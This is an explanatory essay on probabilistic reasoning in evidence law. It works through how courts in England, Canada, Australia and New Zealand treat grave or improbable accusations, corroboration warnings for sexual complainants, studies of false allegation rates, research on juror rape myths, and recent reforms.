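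Eidels also asks whether Bea would need more evidence than Alex to be convinced of theory A. She would if she started with a lower prior, but she should give each new experiment the same likelihood ratio as he does.

In the Transparent Psi Project, the laboratory at the University of Padua was in Bea's position. Its leader, Patrizio Tressoldi, had co-written a review that found strong support for telepathy in ganzfeld experiments. He scored 23 out of 36 on a questionnaire about belief in the paranormal, compared with a median of 1.5 among the laboratory leaders. He also co-wrote the paper that reports the failure. Kekecs and colleagues found no sign that the beliefs of the experimenters or laboratory leaders affected how often participants guessed correctly. The data went directly to a public website and the analysis was fixed in advance, so laboratory leaders would have found it hard to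 change a result they disliked, whatever they believed. If Alex and Bea had worked under the same rules, both of their reports would have had a likelihood ratio of 4.

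## Improbable accusations in the civil courts

A civil judge has to decide a case on whatever evidence the two sides bring, whereas scientists can wait for a better experiment. The usual standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. A person who makes an allegation must show that it is more likely true than not, which means a posterior probability above 50%. This suits an ordinary dispute over money, because wrongly awarding someone £10,000 does about as much harm as wrongly refusing it.

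Civil judges also hear accusations of fraud, rape and child abuse. Nobody goes to prison if the judge believes the accuser, but the accused may lose a career or custody of a child. Courts in several countries disagreed for decades about whether such accusations need stronger evidence. In the divorce case *Bater v. Bater* (1950), the English judge Lord Denning said that the civil standard included degrees of probability, and that a court should require a degree "commensurate with the occasion". He could have meant that grave accusations are less likely to be true, which concerns the prior probability, or that mistakes about them do more harm, which concerns the standard of proof. Judges who repeated his phrase often didn't say which they meant.

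### The English cases

In *Re H*, decided in December 1995 and reported in 1996, a teenage girl said that her mother's partner had repeatedly raped her. A jury had acquitted him, but the local council wanted to take her younger sisters into care. The judge who heard the council's case thought there was a real possibility that the girl was telling the truth, but was not sure enough to find that she was. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected the council's appeal by three votes to two.

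Lord Nicholls, for the majority, said that the standard was still the balance of probabilities, but that graver events are usually less likely. He thought a stepfather was less likely to have repeatedly raped a girl than to have lost his temper and slapped her. *Evidence allowed*, an online summary of the case, quotes his principle, which follows from Bayes' rule: "The more improbable the event, the stronger must be the evidence".

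But Nicholls added that his approach also accommodated an "instinctive feeling" that a court should be more sure before finding a serious allegation proved. That is a reason for a higher standard of proof, and a judge who acts on it as well as on the low prior counts the gravity of the accusation against the accuser twice. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 18. The accusation is then 67% likely and should succeed. It fails if the judge also requires 75% certainty because the accusation is serious. It also fails if the judge counts the low prior twice, cutting the ratio to 6 because such things rarely happen, which leaves the accusation only 40% likely.

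Many practitioners took *Re H* to have raised the standard of proof. Maclean and Hall, in *The standard of proof in children cases*, write that from 1996 people generally accepted that serious allegations about children had to meet an "enhanced standard of proof". Lord Lloyd, who dissented in *Re H*, had warned that it would be bizarre if a council found it harder to protect a child when it feared worse harm.

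The next important case, *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman (AP)* (2001), concerned a Pakistani minister of religion living in England, whom the Home Secretary wanted to deport for supporting terrorism abroad. A special tribunal required the Home Secretary to prove the allegations to a "high civil balance of probabilities" and decided that he hadn't. In the House of Lords, Lord Hoffmann called this phrase an unfortunate mixed metaphor, because the civil standard always means more likely than not. He said he would need more cogent evidence to believe that an animal seen walking in Regent's Park, in London, was a lioness than to believe that it was an Alsatian. The two claims differ in their prior probability, as did the drivers' reports of a deer and a bigfoot.

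The lioness example explains improbability well because it involves no accusation. Hoffmann then said that, for the same reason, a civil court generally needs cogent evidence of fraud or other reprehensible behaviour. That is true only where such behaviour is rare in the circumstances, and the example gives no reason to think it always is.

Seven years later, *Re B* (2008) concerned a girl, known as R, who had accused her stepfather of sexual abuse. The court had to decide whether younger children in the family were at risk. The judge found most of the family unreliable. After a 30-day hearing, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Important House of Lords Case on Standard of Proof in Care Proceedings*, he could not say that abuse was more likely than not. He found only "a real possibility" of it, as The National Archives' *B (Children)* records. The children's guardian asked the House of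 Lords to let courts act on a real possibility, and the Lords refused.

They used the occasion to clear up the confusion about grave accusations. The official report of a later Canadian case, reprinted in the Competition Bureau's *Book of Authorities* (2019), quotes the main passages. Hoffmann said "once and for all" that there is only one civil standard. Baroness Hale said that this standard stays the same however grave the accusation is and however much depends on the outcome. She pointed out that a wrong decision is serious either way, because a child may lose her family or stay in danger.

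Hale also denied that seriousness has any "logical or necessary connection" with probability. Murder is rare, but it is not at all improbable when someone finds a body with its throat cut and no weapon nearby. Parents' abuse of alcohol or drugs can do serious harm and is all too common. She agreed that an animal on a lawn where people walk their dogs is more likely to be a dog than a lion, but said that one seen "next to the lions' enclosure when the door is open" may well be more likely to be a lion.

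On the same day, in another case, the Lords described the civil standard as "finite and unvarying" but added that a court might have to look at some facts more critically or anxiously than others. *In the Matter of D (2008)*, a summary by the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association, records both points. The second point would allow differential scrutiny if judges applied that extra care only to the accuser's evidence, and would do less damage if they examined the denial just as closely.

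### When an allegation is not proved

In *Re B*, Hoffmann compared the law to a binary system whose only values are zero and one. If the party who must prove a fact fails to do so, the court treats it as not having happened. This gives a clear answer but discards information. Suppose a judge thinks it 40% likely that a man abused his stepdaughter, and that if he did, there is a 30% chance he will abuse her sister. The sister's risk from this source is 12%, but the court must proceed as though it were zero.

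The rule protects families from losing children because of an accusation that nobody can prove or disprove. It concerns when the state may act, so it belongs to the standard of proof. Applying it gives a judge no reason to think that the girl lied.

In *Rehman*, by contrast, Hoffmann had said that a standard of proof was not very helpful for judging someone's future danger. The Home Secretary could consider the evidence as a whole, even if he could not prove each allegation. If three independent allegations are each 40% likely, the chance that at least one is true is 78%, although a court that took them one at a time would find none proved. Parliament had given the Home Secretary wide discretion over national security, whereas judges in care cases must base their predictions on facts they have found. That explains the difference in law, but an unproved allegation is equally good evidence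 of future danger in both kinds of case.

### Comparing the possible causes

Hale's example of the open enclosure shows that a prior probability depends on what people already know. In cases of suspected child abuse, the judge usually knows that the child has an injury. Suppose, using invented figures, that 200 babies in every million suffer a certain kind of leg fracture.

| Cause of the fracture | Number per million babies | Share of all babies | Share of babies with the fracture |
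|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse | 80 | 0.008% | 40% |
| Accident | 100 | 0.010% | 50% |
| Bone disease | 20 | 0.002% | 10% |

The court already knows that the baby has the fracture, so the useful comparison is between the 80 cases caused by abuse and the 120 with other causes, which gives prior odds of abuse of 2 to 3. A lawyer for the parents could truthfully say that only one baby in 12,500 suffers this fracture through abuse, but the accidents and diseases that cause it are rare too.

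Suppose X-rays show older fractures and the parents keep changing their story, and that this evidence is six times as likely if the cause was abuse as if it was not. The odds of abuse become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A judge who started from the figure for all babies and applied the same evidence would put the probability of abuse at about 0.05% and send the baby home. That judge would have left out the fracture itself, which is more than 8,000 times as common among babies whose leg someone has broken as among all other babies.

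A mistake in the opposite direction helped convict Sally Clark. Even if the chance of two natural deaths in a family like hers had been as low as the paediatrician said, the jury would still have needed to compare it with the chance of a mother killing two babies, which is also extremely small.

Choosing a narrower comparison class can lead to double counting. A judge might start with injured babies whose parents keep changing their story, among whom abuse is more common than among injured babies in general. The changing story has already raised the prior, so the judge must not count it again as evidence. The class should also be defined by facts that bear on the cause of the injury. If poor families come to court more often only because social workers watch them more closely, a family's poverty is weak evidence of who broke the baby's leg.

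Often there is no injury to examine, only an accusation. The judge should then start with how rare the offence is, but must compare that with how rare false accusations are. Suppose that one supervisor in 1,000 abuses a particular child in his care, that one victim in ten ever makes an accusation, and that one in 20,000 children who were not abused makes a false one. The accusation has a likelihood ratio of 2,000 and is about 67% likely to be true. If false accusations are ten times as common, the ratio is 200 and the probability falls to about 17%.

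### *F.H. v. McDougall*

In *F.H. v. McDougall* (2008), the Supreme Court of Canada considered an accusation of this kind. F.H. had been a pupil at the Sechelt Indian Residential School in British Columbia. The Canadian government funded the school, and a Catholic order, the Oblates of Mary Immaculate, ran it. F.H. said that Ian McDougall, a supervisor, had raped him four times in the supervisors' washroom during the 1968–69 school year, when F.H. was about ten. He told nobody until about 2000, and sued that December.

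*F.H., et al. v. Ian Hugh McDougall, et al* (2008) records a 13-day trial in which the judge considered evidence from 11 witnesses. McDougall denied the abuse and said that boys were never taken into that washroom. F.H. had earlier said that the rapes happened every ten days or two weeks, rather than four times in all. The trial judge, Justice Gill, acknowledged this discrepancy and that someone might easily have discovered assaults committed in the way F.H. described. But she believed him because he had been consistent about what happened, where and when, and because the way the story came out did not suggest that he had invented it.

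Gill did not accept everything the former pupils said. Another man made similar claims in the same trial, and she decided that he had not proved he was sexually assaulted.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal reversed Gill's finding by two to one. Justice Rowles held that Gill had not scrutinised the evidence as the law required and, given the serious inconsistencies in F.H.'s evidence, should have asked whether he had proved his case to a standard "commensurate with the allegation". Another inconsistency was that F.H.'s original claim had alleged only attempted intercourse. Justice Southin thought that a judge who preferred the plaintiff's word to the defendant's needed a reason based on evidence "other than that of the plaintiff". Justice Ryan, dissenting, pointed out that Gill had stated the more demanding standard at the start of her reasons and that nothing showed she had failed to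 apply it.

The Supreme Court unanimously restored Gill's finding. Writing for the court, Justice Rothstein listed five ways courts had treated serious accusations in civil cases and rejected them all as legal rules.

| Approach | What it changes | Rothstein's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the criminal standard | Standard of proof | That standard belongs with the presumption of innocence, which civil cases do not have |
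| Apply a standard between the civil and the criminal | Standard of proof | Judges can understand "more likely than not", but not 60% or 70% |
| Scrutinise the evidence with greater care | Degree of scrutiny | This implies that judges may take less care in other cases |
| Require clear, convincing and cogent evidence | Unclear | Evidence must always be clear, convincing and cogent, and there is no objective measure of this |
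| Require stronger evidence for improbable events | Allowance for the prior | Improbability depends on the circumstances, so no rule can say how much it should count |

Rothstein's objection to greater scrutiny seems right, and it answers anyone who makes an isolated demand for rigor well. If F.H.'s inconsistencies deserved close attention, so would those of a plaintiff in a dispute about a roof. His objection to an intermediate standard is weaker, since people act on a 70% chance of rain without difficulty. He had a better point when he said it would be odd for a judge to find that something probably happened and then treat it as not having happened.

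Only the fifth approach follows from the arithmetic, and Rothstein did not forbid it. He said that judges may consider inherent improbability where appropriate, but that no rule can determine when they should or how much weight to give it. Code, in *Cases Considered*, called these inherent probabilities "mysterious", and the judgment does give little guidance on how to estimate them. Hale's example, which Rothstein quoted, at least shows where to begin estimating them.

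Rothstein also rejected Southin's demand for independent support. Corroboration is helpful, he said, but the law does not require it. Sexual assaults usually happen in private, and after several decades there may be no other evidence. He added that a civil court that insisted on corroboration would be requiring more than a criminal court does.

The probabilities support him. As with the falling stones that Pringle never heard about, a lack of evidence counts against a claim only if evidence would probably have turned up had the claim been true. Corroboration of a private assault decades ago would seldom turn up even if the assault happened, so its absence hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if a dozen people were supposedly in the room and none of them remembers anything. A bare denial is also weak evidence, because nearly everyone denies such an accusation, guilty or not, though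 the details of the denial may be worth more. So a judge need not be left undecided when it is one person's word against another's.

But the decision makes a trial judge's findings difficult to check. Rothstein said that if a responsible judge finds for the plaintiff, an appeal court must accept that the evidence was clear and convincing enough for that judge. The court also acknowledged that judges may find it very difficult to explain why they believed one witness and not another. An appeal court can still correct an obvious and important error, but it would have trouble noticing that a judge had believed a witness for a bad reason if the judge never stated that reason.

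### Australia and New Zealand

Australian courts give more weight to the gravity of an accusation. Their leading case began when Frederick Briginshaw petitioned for divorce, alleging that his wife, Clarice, had committed adultery. The evidence was all conversations. According to the official report of the High Court of Australia, the trial judge admitted he did not know what to believe. He said that in an ordinary civil case he might well have found the probabilities in the husband's favour, but he was not satisfied beyond reasonable doubt and dismissed the petition. In 1938 the High Court ruled that he had used the wrong standard. It still dismissed the appeal because, according to Chamberlains' *You Better Back That Up! The Briginshaw Principle*, it thought the husband would have lost on the lower standard too.

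Justice Dixon's opinion became the authority on serious allegations. He said that whether a court should be reasonably satisfied depends on the seriousness of the allegation, the "inherent unlikelihood" of the event and the gravity of the consequences. For a grave matter, "inexact proofs, indefinite testimony, or indirect inferences" are not enough. Unlikelihood affects the prior, and the consequences affect how sure a court should be before it acts. Seriousness can mean either, so a judge who considers all three separately could easily count the unlikelihood or the consequences twice.

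Dixon had a further concern, which the English and Canadian judgments mostly leave aside. Alexi's *What is the test for proving an allegation of sexual assault?* quotes his view that a court must feel "an actual persuasion" that something happened, and cannot rely on "a mere mechanical comparison of probabilities". Suppose 60% of the taxis in a town belong to one company and an unidentified taxi injures a pedestrian. It is more likely than not that one of the company's taxis did it, but few people would think the company should pay on that ground alone. It is reasonable to want evidence about the particular accident, but it is just as reasonable when the taxi has only scratched a door, so Dixon's concern doesn't explain why courts should treat grave accusations differently.

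New Zealand's Supreme Court took a similar view to Dixon's in *Z v Dental Complaints Assessment Committee* (2008), a disciplinary case about a dentist's alleged misconduct. The majority rejected the criminal standard because discipline is meant to protect the public and maintain professional standards, not to punish. They kept the balance of probabilities but said that judges should apply it flexibly, requiring stronger evidence for more serious allegations. They saw this flexibility as a description of how judges naturally assess evidence when much depends on the answer, not as a third standard. *Our ethos is different from yours* (2008), a post on a New Zealand criminal law blog, contrasts this conservatism with the Canadian court's readiness to change the law a few months later.

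The two approaches often lead to the same result, because serious accusations are often also improbable. They differ most over an accusation that is serious but not improbable, such as a claim that a parent with a long history of heavy drinking was drunk while looking after a baby. Hale would ask only whether the claim was more likely than not to be true. Under the flexible approach, a judge might want stronger evidence because the parent could lose the child.

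The majority in *Z* was reasonably concerned that a mistaken finding can end a dentist's career. But a mistake in the dentist's favour may leave patients in danger, and the gravity of the charge makes both mistakes worse. As in criminal trials, the threshold depends on the relative harm of the two mistakes. A court that wants more evidence should therefore explain why one mistake is worse than the other. It can do this without deciding that the accuser is less believable.

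### The rule in 2025 and 2026

In England, *Re B* is still the main authority. LCCSA's *Practice and Procedure* reports that the UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords, repeated in 2009 that the standard does not vary with the gravity of the misconduct or its consequences. The law reporting body ICLR lists *Re B* among the cases cited in the 2025 edition of *Blackstone's Criminal Practice*, a standard manual for lawyers. Hoffmann allowed one exception to the single standard. He left in place earlier decisions that applied the criminal standard to certain civil proceedings with serious consequences, such as those over antisocial behaviour orders.

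Canadian courts still follow *McDougall*, which Ontario's Court of Appeal cited in May 2025. A judge may consider how improbable an accusation is but may not raise the standard of proof or require corroboration.

In Australia, Dixon's approach is now partly in legislation. Section 140 of the federal Evidence Act sets the balance of probabilities as the civil standard and requires courts to consider the gravity of the matters alleged. vLex's *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938) lists later cases that rely on both the section and Dixon's opinion, including one about alleged abuse at a childcare centre. The section does not mention the improbability of the allegation, but it allows courts to consider other matters, so a judge can still consider how likely the allegation is in the circumstances.

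## Complainants in sexual offence trials

A criminal court must be sure of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, whether the charge is burglary, rape or murder. For most of the twentieth century, English judges in sexual offence trials also had to warn the jury about believing the complainant, the person who says they are the victim. This warning concerned a class of witness, whereas the civil courts argued over whether a grave accusation needs stronger proof.

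### The corroboration warning

Until 1995, a judge in England and Wales had to warn the jury that it was dangerous to convict on a complainant's uncorroborated evidence in a sexual case. Judges had to give the same warning about accomplices who testified for the prosecution and, until 1988, about children who gave evidence on oath. If a child was too young to take the oath, the jury could not convict on the child's word alone. In the other cases, jurors could still convict after hearing the warning, but the Court of Appeal often quashed the conviction if the judge forgot to give it.

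Under *R v Baskerville* (1916), corroboration had to come from a source independent of the witness and connect the defendant with the crime. If a woman told a friend the same night that a man had raped her, the friend's evidence didn't count as corroboration, because the friend had heard the story from her.

Judges gave a different reason for doubting each class of witness. An accomplice might shift the blame or hope for a lighter sentence, and a child might imagine things or repeat what an adult had suggested. On complainants, they often repeated the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that rape is an accusation "easily to be made and hard to be proved", and harder still for an innocent man to answer. In *R v Henry and Manning* (1968), Lord Justice Salmon said experience had shown that girls and women sometimes tell entirely false stories, for many reasons and "sometimes for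 no reason at all".

The reason for doubting accomplices is the best of the three, because a jury can see whether the accomplice has struck a deal. Salmon's reason is much weaker. A judge doesn't learn from an acquittal whether the complainant lied. If judges counted the stories they had disbelieved as false, their "experience" was partly a record of their own doubts, like Hume's list of false miracles. And if women lie for no reason at all, a complainant gains nothing by showing that she had no motive to lie.

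Hale was right that rape accusations are hard to answer, but so is any accusation about something that happened in private, such as a demand for a bribe. Judges had no duty to warn juries about people who reported bribes. In principle, if a woman testified that a man had raped her and then stolen her purse, the judge had to warn the jury about her evidence of the rape but not her evidence of the theft.

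### Abolition in England and the sequel in Australia

Parliament abolished the duty to warn juries about convicting on uncorroborated evidence for children in the Criminal Justice Act 1988, and for accomplices and sexual complainants in the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. Defence lawyers then argued that judges should keep giving the old warning at their discretion, since the reasons for it hadn't changed. In *R v Makanjuola* (1995) the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Taylor, rejected this argument. He said a judge may urge caution about any witness, but needs an evidential basis for thinking that this witness may be unreliable, and a defence barrister's suggestion in cross-examination is not enough. If there is evidence that the witness has lied, has made false complaints before or bears the defendant a grudge, the judge may go further and advise the jury to look for supporting evidence.

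Taylor's rule fits well with a probabilistic treatment of testimony. A grudge is an equally good reason to lower the likelihood ratio of a witness's testimony whether the witness alleges rape or theft.

Australian states also abolished the warning, but it came back in another form. *Longman v The Queen* (1989) concerned a man convicted in Western Australia of indecently dealing with his stepdaughter more than 20 years earlier. The High Court accepted that judges could no longer warn juries about complainants as a class. But it held that the delay had left the defendant unable to test her evidence properly, so the judge should have warned the jury that convicting on it alone would be dangerous unless, after examining it with great care, they were satisfied that it was true.

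Long delays do handicap a defendant. Suppose half of all innocent defendants could produce an alibi at a prompt trial, and no guilty ones could. Failing to produce an alibi would then double the odds of guilt. After 20 years almost nobody could produce one, so the failure would be almost no evidence of guilt, and a jury may need a judge to point this out. But people who were abused as children often take decades to report it, so a warning based on delay applied to many of the same witnesses as the old warning. In *Doggett v The Queen* (2001), the High Court required the delay warning even though the prosecution had supporting evidence, including a recorded telephone call.

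Later statutes kept the useful part of the earlier warnings about delay. Under section 165B of the New South Wales Evidence Act, if the defence asks, judges tell the jury about any significant disadvantage that delay has caused the defendant. The passage of time alone does not count as such a disadvantage, and judges must not say that delay makes it dangerous to convict. Victoria's Jury Directions Act 2015 also forbids judges and lawyers to suggest that complainants are an unreliable class of witness.

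### Testimonial injustice and the credibility discount

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named the wrong that critics saw in the old warning. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), she says that a speaker suffers testimonial injustice when a hearer gives the speaker too little credibility because of prejudice. In the central cases, the prejudice concerns a social identity, such as race or sex, and affects the person in many parts of life. Fricker thinks this wrongs people as knowers, in addition to any practical harm it does them. A hearer who makes an innocent mistake, such as taking a shy witness for an evasive one, does not commit this injustice.

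Her main example is Tom Robinson in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man in 1930s Alabama whom a white jury disbelieves because of his race. Robinson is the defendant, falsely accused of rape. So the concept applies to the accused as well as the accuser, and nobody can apply it by deciding in advance which of them to believe.

An acquittal alone doesn't show testimonial injustice. If an unprejudiced jury would have thought the complainant 85% likely to be telling the truth, it should acquit. But if an unprejudiced jury would have been 98% sure, and the actual jury acquitted because prejudice lowered its confidence to 85%, it has wronged her.

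Deborah Tuerkheimer, an American law professor and former prosecutor, applied a similar idea to rape in *Incredible Women* (2017). She calls an unwarranted reduction in belief a "credibility discount". She argued that although legislatures had repealed most of the formal rules against complainants, the discount survived in the decisions of police officers, who may close a case before it reaches a jury. In *Credible* (2021), she adds that an accuser makes three claims: that the alleged conduct happened, that it was wrong and that it matters. Better evidence can settle only the first, so persuading someone who believes the accuser but thinks the matter trivial takes a different kind of argument.

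It is hard to show that a particular reduction in belief is unwarranted. Police may drop more rape cases than burglary cases because rapes less often leave independent evidence, and that would not be a discount in Tuerkheimer's sense. To identify a discount, a researcher needs either to know how often complainants tell the truth or to change an irrelevant detail and see whether belief changes, as Mahoney did with his referees.

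### How many allegations are false

Philip Rumney's review *False Allegations of Rape* (2006) found published estimates of the rate of false allegations ranging from 1.5% to 90%. Much of the spread comes from differences in what the researchers counted. Eugene Kanin's *False Rape Allegations* (1994) used the files of one small American city. Liz Kelly, Jo Lovett and Linda Regan studied English cases for the Home Office in *A Gap or a Chasm?* (2005). David Lisak and colleagues read ten years of reports to an American university in *False Allegations of Sexual Assault* (2010). Claire Ferguson and John Malouff combined earlier studies in *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports* (2016).

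| Study | Cases | What counted as false | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanin | 109 | The complainant told police she had made it up | 41% |
| Kelly, Lovett and Regan | 2,643 | Police called it false | 8% |
| The same, stricter test | 2,643 | Police had strong grounds for calling it false | about 3% |
| Lisak and colleagues | 136 | An investigation found evidence that no assault had happened | 5.9% |
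| Ferguson and Malouff | 7 studies | Police had confirmed that it was false | 5.2% |

Kanin's figure is the least reliable. The police he studied routinely offered complainants a lie-detector test, and a genuine victim who felt disbelieved might have withdrawn her story to end the matter. Kanin had no independent way to check whether this had happened.

The low figures have the opposite weakness, because they count only the allegations that someone showed to be false. Of Lisak's 136 cases, 8 were false by his definition and 48 led to a prosecution or disciplinary action. The other 80 went no further or lacked enough information to classify. So the study shows that about 6% of the allegations were demonstrably false. Nobody knows whether most of the rest were true, though people often quote such figures as if the other 94% were.

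Counting prosecutions gives a lower number still. A 2013 report for the Crown Prosecution Service, led by the barrister Alison Levitt, found 35 prosecutions for false allegations of rape over 17 months, compared with 5,651 prosecutions for rape. But this count can miss false allegations, because prosecutors bring charges only when they can prove the person lied and think a prosecution is worthwhile.

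These figures don't measure the probability that a defendant is guilty. If jurors took a false-report rate of 5% to mean that 95% of defendants were guilty, they would start at odds of 19 to 1 and be close to convicting before they heard a witness. False reports may be rarer among cases that reach trial, because some never name anyone and prosecutors drop many weak cases. But an honest complainant may identify the wrong man, and a man who reasonably believed that she consented has not committed rape under English law. The figures still undermine Salmon's claim. A special warning would be justified only if false reports were much more common for sexual offences than for other crimes, and the better studies provide no evidence of that.

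### What jurors believe

Jurors may discount a complainant's evidence without any warning from a judge. The Law Commission's *Evidence in sexual offences prosecutions* (2025) defines rape myths as sincere but false beliefs about sexual violence that come from stereotypes. One such myth is that victims always report rape promptly, when most never report it.

The evidence that myths influence verdicts comes mainly from mock juries. In Louise Ellison and Vanessa Munro's *Reacting to Rape* (2009), volunteers watched actors and barristers perform a short trial, then deliberated in groups. The performances varied in whether the complainant had injuries, how soon she reported the rape and whether she was calm in court. Volunteers often treated a lack of injury, a delay or a calm manner as a reason to doubt her. In a companion experiment, guidance from a judge or an expert made people less likely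 to hold delay and calmness against her, but it hardly changed their belief that she would have fought back if she had been raped.

The largest British study, *Scottish Jury Research* (Ormston and colleagues, 2019), used 64 mock juries with 969 members in total, half of which watched a filmed rape trial. James Chalmers, Fiona Leverick and Munro analysed the deliberations of those juries and found that jurors repeatedly argued that a genuine victim would have resisted harder or had worse injuries.

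Cheryl Thomas surveyed real jurors for *The 21st Century Jury* (2020) because mock jurors are mostly volunteers and know that their verdict won't send anyone to prison. She questioned 771 people from 65 juries just after they had given their verdicts, and almost everyone she asked took part. Only a few per cent agreed that rape always leaves bruises, that a victim will always fight back or that provocative clothing invites rape. More were unsure about some other matters, such as how emotional a complainant would be in court. Thomas concluded that hardly any jurors believe the rape myths that are supposedly widespread.

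Chalmers, Leverick and Munro replied in 2021 that the question was still unsettled. Thomas had questioned jurors after their service, by which time some had heard a judge's directions about myths, and many had tried other kinds of crime. The statements she gave them were blunt, so jurors could easily see which answer was respectable. Agreeing with a general statement also differs from reasoning about a particular woman. Thomas defended her findings in the same journal, and the Law Commission notes that a New Zealand study of real jurors found some illegitimate reasoning among them.

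Both sets of results may be right, because someone can deny that victims always fight back and still greatly overestimate how many do. Suppose a juror thinks that 80% of genuine victims resist, the true figure is 40%, and half of all false accounts describe resistance. An account without resistance then has a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which slightly favours the complainant, but the juror treats it as 0.4, which counts heavily against her. This juror would pass Thomas's test but fail Ellison and Munro's. A survey that asked for percentages could detect the mistake.

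Conviction rates can't show whether jurors discount complainants' evidence, because jurors see only the cases that police and prosecutors thought strong enough to bring. Thomas later found that juries in England and Wales convicted on 58% of rape charges between 2007 and 2021, so they are plainly willing to believe complainants. But if jurors discount complainants' evidence and prosecutors know it, prosecutors will bring stronger cases, and the conviction rate may be high anyway.

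### The Law Commission's report and the Courts and Tribunals Bill

The Law Commission, an independent body that advises the government on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in July 2025 that the evidence about jurors was mixed but that there was a risk worth reducing. It rejected calls to abolish juries in sexual offence trials. Its other main recommendations include better directions to juries, compulsory training for lawyers, and free-standing legal advice for complainants whose private records or sexual history the court may examine.

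The hardest question was when a jury should hear about a complainant's sexual behaviour on other occasions. Section 41 of the Youth Justice and Criminal Evidence Act 1999 bars the defence from introducing such evidence except in listed situations. Penney Lewis (2026), in *Evidence to the House of Commons Public Bill Committee*, explains that critics found the list too complex, and both too broad and too restrictive. The Law Commission, where she is the commissioner for criminal law, proposed two tests instead. The evidence would need substantial probative value on an important issue, and admitting it must not significantly prejudice the proper administration of justice. When applying the second test, the judge would have to consider the complainant's privacy, the defendant's right to a fair trial and the risk of introducing myths.

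The word "substantial" excludes evidence that is only slightly relevant. If 33% of complainants who had consented had recently slept with someone else, compared with 30% of those who hadn't consented, the likelihood ratio would be 1.1, and a juror who thought consent 50% likely should then think it 52% likely. A juror who believed that such women are more willing to consent to anyone, or less truthful, might move much further. Excluding evidence this weak loses little information and prevents a larger error.

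In December 2025 the justice minister Alex Davies-Jones (2025), in *Use of Evidence in Sexual Offence Prosecutions*, announced legislation based on parts of the report. It would change the rule on sexual behaviour and require a proper evidential basis before the defence could say that a complainant had made false allegations before. An earlier allegation that led to no charge would not be enough. Evidence that a complainant had claimed compensation as a victim of crime would also need substantial probative value. Genuine victims are entitled to claim too, so a claim alone is weak evidence of whether the crime happened.

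The government also wants juries to hear about a defendant's earlier convictions for any kind of domestic abuse. A jury could then learn that he had once hit a former partner, but often not that the complainant had slept with someone else the week before. This looks like a double standard. The defence is that violence towards a partner is much better evidence of further violence than consent to one man is of consent to another. That may well be true, but Parliament should want figures for the two likelihood ratios being compared.

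Lewis complains that the Bill adopts only the first of the Law Commission's tests. The Bill therefore omits the judge's duty to consider the complainant's privacy and the express duty to consider the defendant's right to a fair trial. The Law Commission designed the second test so that evidence necessary for a fair trial would always be admitted.

The government introduced the Courts and Tribunals Bill in February 2026. UK Parliament's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026) records that the bill passed the Commons on 13 October and reached its report stage in the Lords on 1 December. It still needs a third reading there and royal assent.

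On the day of the report stage, ministers announced another change. The Ministry of Justice's *Rape victims protected from victim blaming in the courtroom* (2026) says that judges will have to warn juries against false assumptions about people who delay reporting, freeze during an attack or speak to the attacker afterwards, which judges can already do. Scottish Legal News' *Judges to be required to address rape myths in sexual offence trials* reports that the new duty would apply in every sexual case unless the judge thought the directions unnecessary. The announcement followed the trial of Russell Brand, whose barrister had asked why the complainants hadn't fought back. The jury convicted Brand of rape and sexual assault. Levitt, by now a peer and former justice minister, led the calls for the change, though she described the judge's directions in Brand's trial as apparently exemplary and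 said that most judges already handle these issues well.

### Unfounded assumptions about the accused

If courts protect complainants from unfounded assumptions, defendants may reasonably ask for the same. The Supreme Court of Canada considered this in *R. v. Kruk* (2024). Christopher Kruk had found a drunk and distressed woman in Vancouver one night and taken her to his house. She testified that she woke to find him penetrating her. The defence said she was mistaken, but the trial judge convicted him, reasoning that a woman was extremely unlikely to be mistaken about that feeling. British Columbia's Court of Appeal overturned the conviction because nothing in evidence supported this generalisation. It relied on a recent line of cases that treated any ungrounded "common-sense" assumption about human behaviour as an error of law.

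The Supreme Court restored the conviction and rejected that rule. Canadian law already treats reliance on myths about complainants as an error of law, because those myths denied women equal treatment and had once been part of the law. The court saw no similar history behind assumptions in general. It reasoned that nobody can judge a witness without some common sense, and that an appeal court can still step in if an assumption was clearly wrong and affected the result. It added that defendants have their own protections, including the presumption of innocence, and that a judge who assumes defendants will lie to escape conviction makes an error of law.

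Law360's *SCC rejects rule for appellate review of credibility reliability findings* quotes both sides. Canada's Criminal Lawyers' Association objected to "speculative stereotype-based reasoning" that helps convict people. Megan Stephens, a lawyer who welcomed the ruling, feared that the opposite result would have forced complainants to give "incredibly invasive testimony" about their sexual pasts to provide judges with evidence for every inference.

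The defence lawyers are right that a false generalisation distorts the weighing of evidence just as much whichever side it favours. If drunk people just waking are wrong about such a sensation one time in ten, a judge who thinks it is one in a thousand will convict some innocent men. But *Kruk* decides how closely an appeal court should check generalisations, and the history of a particular kind of mistake is relevant to that. It doesn't permit judges to rely on false ones. The judge's assumption in this case also seems sound, so the case was a poor test of the rule.

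### Believing the complainant and convicting the accused

A judge can give a complainant full credit and still have to acquit. In *R. v. W.(D.)* (1991), the Supreme Court of Canada set out how to reason when the accused and a prosecution witness contradict each other:

1. If the court believes the accused, it must acquit.
2. If it doesn't believe the accused but his evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, it must acquit.
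3. If his evidence leaves no doubt, the court must still ask whether the evidence it does accept proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

In the 2006 Ontario case *R. v. J.J.R.D.*, a man denied sexually assaulting his young daughter, and his testimony had no obvious flaws. The appeal court held that a judge could explain rejecting it by a "considered and reasoned" acceptance of the evidence against him. This seemed to make convictions easier to explain, and trial judges began to cite the decision when they found nothing wrong with either the complainant's account or the accused's.

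Matthew Berg testified that sex with a hotel receptionist in his room had been consensual. Mach (2026), in *SCC clarifies landmark Ontario criminal case can be relied on in appellate*, reports that the trial judge saw no reason to reject Berg's testimony taken alone, but rejected it because he accepted the receptionist's. On 5 June, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the conviction because the judge's full reasons showed that he had considered Berg's account alongside all the evidence (*R. v. Berg*, 2026). But it told trial judges not to use the Ontario case, *J.J.R.D.*, in this way. A guilty verdict cannot rest only on finding the prosecution's evidence more plausible, according to a passage quoted in National Magazine's *Supreme Court warns judges on how to handle conflicting testimony*.

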